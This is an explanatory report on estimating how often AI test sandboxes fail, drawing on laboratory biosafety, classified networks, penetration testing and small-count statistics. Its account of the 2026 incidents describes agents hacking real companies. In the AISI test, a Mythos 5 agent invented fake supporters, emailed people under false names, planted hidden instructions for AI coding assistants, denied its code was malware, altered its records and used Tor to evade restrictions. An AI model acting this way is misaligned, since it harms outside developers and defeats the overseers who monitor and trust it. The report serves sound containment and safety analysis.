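# Containment failure rates in high-security work and what they imply for AI sandboxes

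## Why look to other fields for a failure rate

Containment means barriers and procedures that keep something dangerous inside a defined boundary. Laboratories contain pathogens, and governments contain secrets. Companies that build AI models now do something similar when they test what a new model can do in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems. Before a developer gives a new model several thousand hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off, it needs to know how likely the sandbox is to fail.

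A developer needs a figure for how often a sandbox fails, or at least a range, because a failure that is very unlikely on any one attempt can become a substantial risk over many. If a sandbox failed once in ten thousand attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one failure in five thousand attempts would be about 39 per cent. It is not obvious where the developer can get a failure rate.

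### What the tests are and why developers run them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as break into computers. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model receives a fictional scenario and learns that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added others, including some that test whether a model can discover previously unknown software flaws. Each attempt by a model at one task is called a run. When Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check in which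 Claude could have reached the internet.

Developers test a model because they have to know what it can do before deciding which safeguards the released version needs. A released Claude model comes with monitoring and with classifiers, which are programs that screen its work for misuse. A test with those safeguards in place would partly measure them instead of the model, so Anthropic leaves them out. It says this practice is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

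Safety depends heavily on containment because the model is untrusted, meaning that nobody can assume it will behave well. This is true of almost any model before release. Safety training helps but does not guarantee good behaviour. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents had all been through safety training, and Anthropic conceded in a later assessment that its audits before release gave no warning of how badly one of them would behave.

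A sandbox has openings by design. The US Committee on National Security Systems (2015), whose glossary sets security terms for federal agencies, defines sandboxing as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". A model under test needs tools and something to attack, and each thing it can reach is an opening that somebody has to configure correctly. A developer could close nearly all the openings, but the test might then be a worse guide to what the model would do in the world. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access brings against the risk.

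### Starting from comparable cases

Forecasters usually advise starting an estimate of the chance of failure with how often similar systems have failed. The estimate can then be adjusted by examining the sandbox itself, which means reading the design, checking the settings, listing the ways out and judging how hard each would be.

Suppose a family with a fenced garden is about to get a dog and wants to know how likely the dog is to escape within a year. They could inspect the fence, find it sound, and conclude that the chance is close to zero. Or they could ask twenty neighbours who keep dogs behind similar fences, and learn that in six of those households the dog escaped in its first year. The twenty households are a reference class, a set of cases treated as comparable. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in that class, here six in twenty, or 30 per cent. If the family adopts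 30 per cent as their estimate before the dog arrives, that figure is their prior, which is a probability, or a spread of possible rates, held before counting any direct evidence.

They should still look at the fence, but only after starting from the 30 per cent figure. A fence half a metre higher than the neighbours' is a reason to go below 30 per cent, and a breed that climbs is a reason to go above it. Eight months without an escape would be direct evidence for a lower estimate.

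The order matters because an inspection covers only the escape routes the inspector thinks of. Suppose most of the neighbours' dogs got out when a visitor left the gate open. Walking along the fence would not reveal that, but the neighbours' count includes those escapes because a count of past cases covers every cause, foreseen or not. Someone who starts from the fence and finds nothing wrong also tends to keep their estimate near zero, since there is no obvious point at which to add 10 or 20 per cent for causes they haven't thought of. An estimate that starts from the neighbours' count already includes that allowance.

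The 2026 incidents were much like the open gate. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. The machines were online, but neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew this. An estimate based on the design as everyone understood it would have put the chance of Claude reaching a real company's systems near zero.

A failure rate drawn from other cases depends on which cases are chosen. A family that wants to know how likely its young husky is to escape learns little from twenty owners of elderly terriers. The family could ask only husky owners, but it might find just two in the neighbourhood, which is too few to support much of a rate. Neighbours may also forget an escape or prefer not to mention it. These problems are worse for an AI sandbox because nothing outside computing closely resembles one, and a rate taken from a virus laboratory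 may lend false precision to a guess.

It is fair to be suspicious of failure rates taken from other fields, and this is a good reason to express the prior as a wide spread of rates instead of a single number. It is a weaker reason to have no prior at all. A developer who starts the tests has already acted as though the chance of failure were tolerably low, which is an estimate that nobody has written down or compared with anything. It is more useful to ask which comparisons are least bad and how far each is likely to mislead.

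### Three fields with longer records

The natural way to estimate how often an AI sandbox will fail is to look at how often other AI sandboxes have failed. But until 2026 there was almost no public record of this, so anyone who wanted a base rate had to take one from fields that had been containing other things for longer.

High-containment biology has the most elaborate barriers. US laboratories grade their work by biosafety level from 1 to 4, and the two strictest levels are relevant here. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department, lists the bacteria behind anthrax and plague as examples for biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), and the viruses behind Ebola disease and smallpox for biosafety level 4 (BSL-4). ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements* requires BSL-3 staff to handle the agent only inside a biosafety cabinet, an enclosed and ventilated workspace.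 They enter the laboratory through two self-closing, interlocked doors. Its windows, floors and walls are sealed, and air flows from the clean areas towards the contaminated ones and is never recirculated. The laboratory decontaminates its waste and keeps its workers under medical surveillance. A BSL-4 laboratory must also be in a separate building or an isolated zone of one, with its own air supply and exhaust. Workers there either do everything inside a cabinet of the most enclosed class or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. They change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, and decontaminate all materials before removing them.

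Much of that list consists of things people have to do correctly every time, and most of the trouble seems to arise there. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, concludes that accidents still occur regularly despite stricter controls, that avoidable human error causes most of them, and that nothing will reduce their probability to zero. It also finds that reporting is poor and that many countries don't require accidents to be reported at all. Even the main American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, is advice and not regulation. Any rate based on published accidents is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

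Classified networks are meant to contain information, and many of their barriers concern people. US Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets a person see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. People ordinarily call this finding of eligibility a security clearance. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a process that starts with a background investigation, leads to a decision based on the results, and continues with further vetting for as long as the person holds the clearance. The strictest technical barrier is the air gap, the physical separation of a network from all less trusted networks. Even so, the Committee on National Security Systems defines an air gap in a way that allows people to transfer data across it manually.

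Classified networks add an intelligent opponent to the comparison. Unlike a virus, a foreign intelligence service can study the defences and may spend years on one network, while an employee with a clearance starts out on the inside. However, governments publish only some of what they know about their own breaches, and their routine security figures can also be unreliable. GAO checked 305 statistics on the clearance process and found 63 per cent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Those statistics concern paperwork, not leaks, but they are a reason for some caution about official counts in this area.

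Penetration testing is an attack on a system, authorised by its owner to find out whether the defences hold. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), specifies that testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". But the British government's guidance on *Penetration testing* requires a public service that hires testers to agree the details beforehand, such as when the tests will happen, whether staff are a target as well as machines, and whether an outside supplier has given permission for an attack on its system. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents were given no such agreement, and their instructions did not say which systems were in scope.

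Penetration testing, the last of these fields, is in one respect the closest to AI sandboxing, because a model in a hacking test does roughly a penetration tester's job. But a penetration test measures the chance of failure once a capable attacker has set to work, which is presumably far higher than the failure rate in a laboratory's records, where nothing is deliberately trying to get out. An AI sandbox could resemble either case, depending on what the model inside does, and the developer does not know that in advance.

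### A direct record, since 2026

AI developers have now reported containment failures of their own, so borrowing a failure rate from other fields is no longer the only option. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work and counts four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, half a year before Delangue's statement.

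So the near-empty record before 2026 was poor evidence that sandboxes were holding, because failures that nobody notices are not counted. Anthropic learned of its first three incidents only by reviewing old transcripts, and the two affected organisations it initially managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The new record is also thin. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. They look more like one kind of fault repeated four times than four independent failures. Anthropic has also tightened its test environments since then, so the current rate may differ from the past one. With so little direct evidence, the result still depends a good deal on the starting estimate. A developer who started near zero and another who started from penetration test results could use the same four incidents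 and reach quite different failure rates for next month's tests.

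## What counts as a containment failure

Two developers who agree on every fact about the 2026 incidents could still count different numbers of failures. One might count every test that ran with a hole in the sandbox, while the other might count only the tests in which a model used the hole to get into a third party's computer. Neither would be wrong, but the first total could be many times the second. Anyone who borrows a failure rate from another field therefore needs to know what that field counted as a failure.

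### From a lapse to harm

A containment accident can involve up to four events. A barrier lapse occurs when a protective layer is missing or not working, whether or not anything gets through. A breach occurs when something contained crosses a boundary it was meant to stay behind. The breach is also an escape if the thing crosses the last boundary and reaches the outside world. Harm is the resulting damage to people, property or a country's interests.

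| Event | Laboratory | Classified network | AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier lapse | A ventilation fan stops | Someone connects a secret network to an ordinary one | A wrong setting leaves the internet reachable |
| Breach | A worker breathes in the pathogen | A secret file lands on the ordinary network | A model gets from its own machine into the developer's network |
| Escape | The worker goes home infectious | A foreign intelligence service obtains the file | A model reaches a computer outside the developer's control |
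| Harm | The worker's family falls ill | The service arrests an informant | The computer's owner loses data |

The events usually happen in this order, but not always. A worker who falls ill has been harmed even if the pathogen never leaves the building. A clever enough attacker can get past a barrier that is working as designed, so a breach can happen without a lapse.

Later events are rarer than earlier ones, often by a lot. Suppose a site has 200 lapses in ten years. Something gets through in 20 of them, it reaches the outside world in two of those, and somebody gets hurt in one of the two. The site could truthfully report 200, 20, two or one failures, depending on which event it counts.

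Different fields count different stages of failure. Studies of laboratory accidents often count laboratory-acquired infections, which workers catch from the material they handle. This undercounts breaches, because it leaves out a splash that infects nobody. The public hears mostly about the large losses from classified networks, which are escapes that did harm. Security officers also deal with spillage, a much more ordinary event in which secret material ends up on a system not authorized to hold it, but they seldom publish the totals. Penetration testers report whether they got in, which is a breach, and list the weaknesses they found, which are lapses. Anthropic counts the incidents in which a Claude model got into somebody else's system, so its total of four leaves out any run that only reached the open internet.

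Comparing the raw totals would therefore mislead, even if they were all accurate. Converting a count of lapses into a count of escapes requires knowing what share of lapses end in an escape, and that share can't be calculated from the records of a field that counts only one of the two.

### Near misses and scope violations

A near miss is a lapse that nothing got through, such as a firewall left open over a weekend when no test was running. Near misses are useful warnings and usually far outnumber failures. But the number recorded depends on how hard people look, so a laboratory that logs every faulty door will seem worse than one that logs none. People also use the term loosely for anything that stopped short of harm, which would include many breaches and even some escapes.

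A scope violation, by contrast, occurs when the operator has deliberately left the boundary open and the contained party goes through it and does something nobody authorized. If a prisoner on day release robs a shop, the prisoner has committed a crime and the governor who approved the release may have made a bad decision, but the prison walls are no weaker than before.

Whether an incident is a containment failure or a scope violation depends on what the operator intended the boundary to be at the time. Anthropic meant its tests to be offline, so containment failed when its models reached real companies.

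### Some hard cases

A worker catching an infection in the laboratory is a breach, because the pathogen has passed from the sample to the worker. It becomes an escape if the worker leaves the building while infectious, even if nobody else catches it. Whether others catch it depends on how contagious the pathogen is and whom the worker meets, which have little to do with how well the laboratory contained it.

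An official who copies a secret file to the wrong network has also caused a breach, even if they notice and delete the copy ten minutes later. Deleting it may prevent an escape if nobody outside the government could reach that network, but it does not undo the crossing. The official may also be wrong to think that nobody else copied the file in those ten minutes.

When a penetration tester breaks in at the owner's invitation, it counts as a breach, because the owner agreed to the attempt but wanted the defences to hold. It should not be added to the year's total, since the attack took place only because the owner ordered it. It belongs in a conditional rate, the chance of failure given that a capable attacker tries. Some owners give the tester a working password at the start to find out how far an intruder could get. Logging in with that password is not a breach, but gaining access beyond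 what it allows is.

The same reasoning applies to a model that its operator has told to escape. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to systematically measure whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps by itself. An agent that succeeds has breached the sandbox under test, and the result belongs in a conditional rate, but the agent has not escaped as long as an outer boundary around that sandbox holds. If it gets through the outer boundary too, that counts as a real escape, even though it was told to try.

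### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI itself supplied the hardest case four months later. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran seven models on the ranges in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking. It had also given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools.

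Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which it did so. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the actions came from one episode, which lasted about 34 hours according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project. Since a human maintainer had to approve the change, the agent invented several people to vouch for the code and push for its acceptance. It also emailed the maintainers under false names and planted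 hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the page. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and had one of its invented people back up the denial. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent noted at one point in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Even so, the agent appears to have gone on treating the developers as part of the scenario.

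The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it ran it in an isolated environment built for such material. The agent briefly had access to that environment, but the isolation seems to have held.

The remaining actions were smaller. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server online and broke into a GitHub account that another agent had created, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

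AISI caught the agents because one of them used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round GitHub's restrictions. AISI's security monitoring flagged the traffic on the morning of 28 July. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* pointed out that the traffic was conspicuous because the agents already had ordinary internet access and no obvious need to hide. The testing team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and roughly an hour after the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

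An hour is quick, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July and went unnoticed for about three days. The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

AISI attributes the misbehaviour partly to persistence. The agent had a difficult task, kept looking for a way to finish it, and eventually tried methods that involved deceiving people. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made this worse by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The prompt can't explain all of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also blames its own choices. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the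 agents not to exploit that access or deceive people, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told.

The accounts of those instructions do not quite match. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the technical report's statement that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet. But Country News, an Australian regional outlet, reported that OpenAI said both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. The prompts may have differed between runs, or the prohibition may have been narrow.

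AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was ready to resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

### Whether to count it

AISI maintains that "this was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment", and the facts make that hard to dispute. AISI had provided the internet connection itself, and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's own systems. The runs therefore provide almost no evidence of how strong AISI's sandbox was.

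Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's NCSC, complained in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so deliberately. A total that mixes these causes is little help to a developer deciding what to fix. Stronger isolation would not have helped AISI, which needed to make a better decision about when to allow internet access. Martin does see one fault common to all the incidents, that nobody was monitoring the tests.

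There is also a reasonable case for calling the incident a barrier lapse, since a protective layer was absent. Willison was surprised that AISI ran the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published a year earlier, describes a sandbox as an isolated environment that limits a model's access to external systems, and a machine with unrestricted internet hardly fits that description. AISI has come close to calling the incident a lapse. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and this one could not have done that. The maintainer who had to fend off a crowd of invented colleagues would have been no worse off if the agent had broken out of a sandbox.

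Counting only breaches would give a perfect record to the most careless operator, one who builds no containment and so has nothing to breach.

Keeping two tallies closes the loophole without calling the incident an escape. **A containment failure is a breach or an escape, in which something crosses a boundary that the operator intended to be closed at the time. Unsanctioned conduct beyond a boundary that the operator had deliberately opened is a scope violation, which is counted separately.** Near misses are left out of both tallies. The careless operator then has no breaches but many scope violations. The words "at the time" rule out hindsight, so AISI's July decision does not become a lapse because AISI now regards open internet access as something to justify case by case.

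By this rule the AISI incident is a scope violation, including GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, even if the prompt did forbid them. Laboratory procedures count as barriers because staff carry them out and they don't depend on the pathogen's cooperation. An instruction to a model does depend on the cooperation of what is being contained, so although it often works, it is no substitute for a barrier.

An experiment on Mythos 5 suggests how often an order not to attack works. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst AISI run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted its malicious code. The model resumes a long task from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still went ahead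 every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in only 3 of 25 attempts. They point out that an operator would more often put such an order in the prompt, where it may be more effective. Even so, a barrier that failed in 3 of 25 attempts would be a poor one.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the failure rate. If the incident counted as a containment failure, AISI's rate would be 10 in 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Under the rule, the rate is zero, but the 122 runs should not be included in the denominator as successes, at least for the boundary between the sandbox and the internet, because that boundary was open and no agent could have broken through it.

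The scope violations are still worth counting because they are evidence of what a model does when it finds an opening. Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with other models. If a developer accidentally left the internet open in one run out of every hundred, and the model behaved as Mythos 5 did, about two runs in a thousand would end with unsanctioned actions against outsiders.

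Simulated tests can add to this evidence without putting anyone at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which every reply from the outside world was fake. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. None of these attempts was a containment failure, because nothing crossed a boundary. The results also may not predict behaviour in real tests, particularly for GPT-6 Astra, because its reasoning included a statement that the replies were fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs. AISI's figure of 21 per cent avoids that problem because it comes from live runs, but they were all part of a single exercise with some faulty prompts. The runs were also not independent, since some agents were using accounts that others had left for them.

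## How a failure rate is measured

A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by an amount of exposure. Developers can measure exposure in many units, so two developers can agree on which incidents to count and still report very different rates.

### Count and exposure

Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, a list of terms used in reliability studies of nuclear reactors, defines exposure time as the time during which the event could happen, and says its units must always be specified. For example, a night when a laboratory is empty counts as exposure time for burglaries but not for spills.

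Suppose a company runs five laboratories for four years and records four breaches. Each laboratory has 20 workers, and each worker spends 1,000 hours a year handling pathogens, opening five tubes an hour. The company could state its failure rate in at least four ways.

| Exposure unit | Total exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-year | 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Worker-year | 400 | 1 in 100 |
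| Person-hour | 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tube opened | 2,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The last rate is 100,000 times smaller than the first, although both describe the same four breaches. An organization that wants to look safe would probably report the last.

The unit can also change which of two sites looks safer. If, over ten years, a laboratory with 10 workers has one breach and a laboratory with 200 workers has five, the larger laboratory's breach rate is five times as high per laboratory-year but only a quarter as high per worker-year.

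The best unit is usually whatever creates a new chance of failure. Spills happen when people open tubes, so tubes are a sensible unit. A backup fan can fail to start each time it is needed in an emergency, so Idaho National Laboratory treats failure on demand separately from failures per hour. An AI sandbox may need two units, test environments and runs, because somebody can choose a wrong network setting each time they set up an environment, and a model can try to get out in every run.

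Published figures sometimes mix units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that Anthropic counted four harmful results among 328 prompts in its report on Claude 2, but had sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is about 1.2 per cent, but Anthropic did not publish enough to calculate the rate per response.

### The range around a small count

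Four breaches in 20 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.2 per laboratory-year, but a count that small depends heavily on luck. The usual way to allow for luck is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen one at a time, independently and at a steady average rate. If the average for a period is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k events is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With a true average of four, the company would see exactly four breaches only about 20 per cent of the time, two or fewer 24 per cent of the time, and seven or more 11 per cent of the time.

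The company uses its count of four breaches to calculate a range for the average, called the exact 95 per cent confidence interval. The lower limit is 1.09, the average at which four or more breaches would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is 10.24, the average at which four or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the limits for other small counts.

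| Events counted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| Upper limit | 3.69 | 5.57 | 7.22 | 8.77 | 10.24 | 11.67 | 13.06 |

Dividing these limits by the exposure gives the limits for the rate. For the company's 20 laboratory-years, they are about 0.05 and 0.51 breaches per laboratory-year, or one every 18 laboratory-years and one every two. With ten times as many breaches over ten times the exposure, the rate would still be 0.2, but the interval for the count would be about 29 to 54, with the upper limit less than twice the lower.

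The 95 per cent describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true average or does not. If many companies built intervals this way, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true average. Because counts are whole numbers, the exact method is slightly cautious, and its intervals are right somewhat more than 95 per cent of the time.

The interval accounts only for chance. It does not get wider if the company missed some breaches, changed its procedures halfway through or measured its exposure badly. These problems often add more uncertainty than chance does, but people tend to treat the interval as the whole of the uncertainty when counts are this small.

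### What a clean record proves

If a developer with no known failures divides its failures by its runs, it gets a failure rate of zero, which is obviously too low. Surgeons had the same problem when keyhole surgery spread and some reported series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple formula, now known as the rule of three, for how high the risk could still be.

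Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut when n is above 30.

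Three hundred clean runs therefore bound the failure rate at about 1 in 100. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact requirements as 29 clean trials for a bound of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. The rule also works for time. Two years without a breach bound the rate at 1.5 breaches a year, which is too loose a bound to be reassuring.

For zero events, the Poisson table gives an upper limit of 3.69, while the rule of three gives 3. The table allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end of the interval. The rule of three puts the whole 5 per cent at the upper end, which is reasonable when the count is zero, because the lower limit is then zero and the true rate cannot be below it.

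A clean record is stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. Kaur gives the example of 520 trials. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, there would be no failures in all 520 only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean record would be good evidence that the rate is lower than that. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be no failures 59 per cent of the time, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the rate is lower.

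The trials must also resemble the conditions the developer cares about. Three thousand clean runs with last year's model on easy tasks set no bound on how often a stronger model will escape during hard ones.

### Small chances over many runs

The same algebra applies to future runs. If each of n independent runs fails with probability p, all n will be clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

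| Chance of failure per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each of n runs has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure is roughly n × p while that product is small, so ten times as many runs carry about ten times the risk. As n × p grows, the chance levels off towards certainty. A developer who does 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should expect one failure on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

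If the developer wants to keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 1 per cent, the table shows that the failure rate has to be about 1 in a million. By the rule of three, proving that from a clean record alone would take about three million clean runs, 300 times as many as the developer plans to do. For the same 1 per cent target, the ratio is 300 whatever the size of the programme, so a developer can't establish this level of safety from clean runs alone. Some of the assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the sandbox.

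### When failures cluster

Both the formula and the rule of three assume that runs are independent. Faults shared between runs violate that assumption, and the resulting error can be very large.

Suppose a developer does 10,000 runs in ten batches of 1,000. Staff set up the sandbox afresh for each batch, with a 1 in 100 chance each time of leaving internet access open. If access is closed, the model never gets out. If it is open, the model gets out in one run in ten. The average failure rate is then 1 in 1,000 per run, and the formula gives a chance of at least one failure above 99.9 per cent. But a failure requires at least one faulty setup among the ten, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent. The expected number of failures is ten whether or not failures cluster, but with clustering most developers would see none, and an unlucky one would probably see about a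 hundred.

Clustering also makes a record with no failures weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If 10,000 independent runs had no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000. But the developer has tested only ten setups, and if none of them was faulty, the chance that a setup is faulty could still be 26 per cent. If a faulty setup lets the model out in one run in ten, the failure rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent, nearly 90 times the first bound.

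Statisticians often correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of trials in a cluster, and ρ measures how closely their outcomes are related, from 0 for no connection to 1 when they are all the same. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide about as much information. In the example, ρ is about 0.1 and the design effect is about 100, so the 10,000 runs are worth roughly 100 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent found by counting setups. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate, but the correction can matter even when clusters aren't large. With 25 trials in each cluster and the same ρ, it reduces the effective number of trials by about 70 per cent.

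A more thorough method treats the failure rate as uncertain. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on drawing many answers from an AI model, averages (1 − θ)^n over a spread of possible rates θ. The chance of a clean record then falls much more slowly as n grows than the simple formula implies. If 10,000 runs share one unknown rate that averages 1 in 1,000, and ρ is again 0.1, the chance of at least one failure is about 6 per cent. Ten times as many runs raise it only to about 8 per cent, because most of the risk lies in whether the developer's sandbox is bad to begin with.

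Barriers can also fail together. If each of two barriers fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But a single wrong setting might disable both. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several layers or sites fail together because they share a fault. *R-BED* therefore assumes independence only when there is evidence for it. Without that evidence, the only certainty is that the two can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, which here is 1 time in 100. A second barrier might therefore divide the risk by 100 or leave it unchanged, depending on what the two have in common.

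### Failures per year and failures per attempt

A site can have few failures because its defences are good or because nobody attacks it. The annual rate does not distinguish the two, but a conditional rate does. A simple product connects these rates:

failures per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt

Suppose skilled attackers try to enter a ministry's network 40 times a year and succeed 5 per cent of the time. The ministry has two breaches a year on average. A provincial archive faces one such attempt every ten years, but the attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, so the archive averages 0.06 breaches a year, or one about every 17 years. The archive is breached far less often even though its defences are much worse. If it started to hold files that attracted as many attempts as the ministry's, it could expect 24 breaches a year.

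"Attempt" also needs a definition. An attacker with a 5 per cent chance on each of 20 independent tries has a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once. But real attackers learn from each try, and Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the result of the last, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. Anyone quoting a conditional rate therefore needs to say whether it applies to a single probe or a whole campaign.

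The product looks like the standard equation for accidents, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the chance that it leads to harm. Wyss (2022), who works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compares the two equations in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* and argues that the resemblance is misleading. Strengthening a building does not make earthquakes less frequent, but attackers choose their targets, so better defences may deter them or send them to the site next door. If the archive halved an attacker's chance of success to 30 per cent, its own breaches might fall by more than half and a neighbour's might rise.

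Attack frequency is also very hard to estimate, since it depends on who the attackers are, what they want and what else they could attack. For long-term planning, Wyss prefers to leave it out and ask how difficult the easiest damaging attack is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues had a similar difficulty in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), when they asked nine security experts how AI would change the risk of one type of cyberattack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each would attack, than about the chance of success. Some of that gap is inevitable, because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

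This objection is weaker for AI sandboxes, because the developer decides how many runs to do. The developer still doesn't know how often the model will try to get out, so the product needs a third term for the attempt rate. If a developer does 50,000 runs a year, the model tries to get out in 1 run in 1,000, and 1 attempt in 50 succeeds, the sandbox will fail about once a year. Wyss's point about attackers applies to the attempt rate, since a model might try more often when it notices an easy way out.

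### Failures that nobody reports

All of these calculations start from a count, and the count includes only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. If detection and reporting are equally likely for every failure, then on average:

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection × chance that a detected failure is reported

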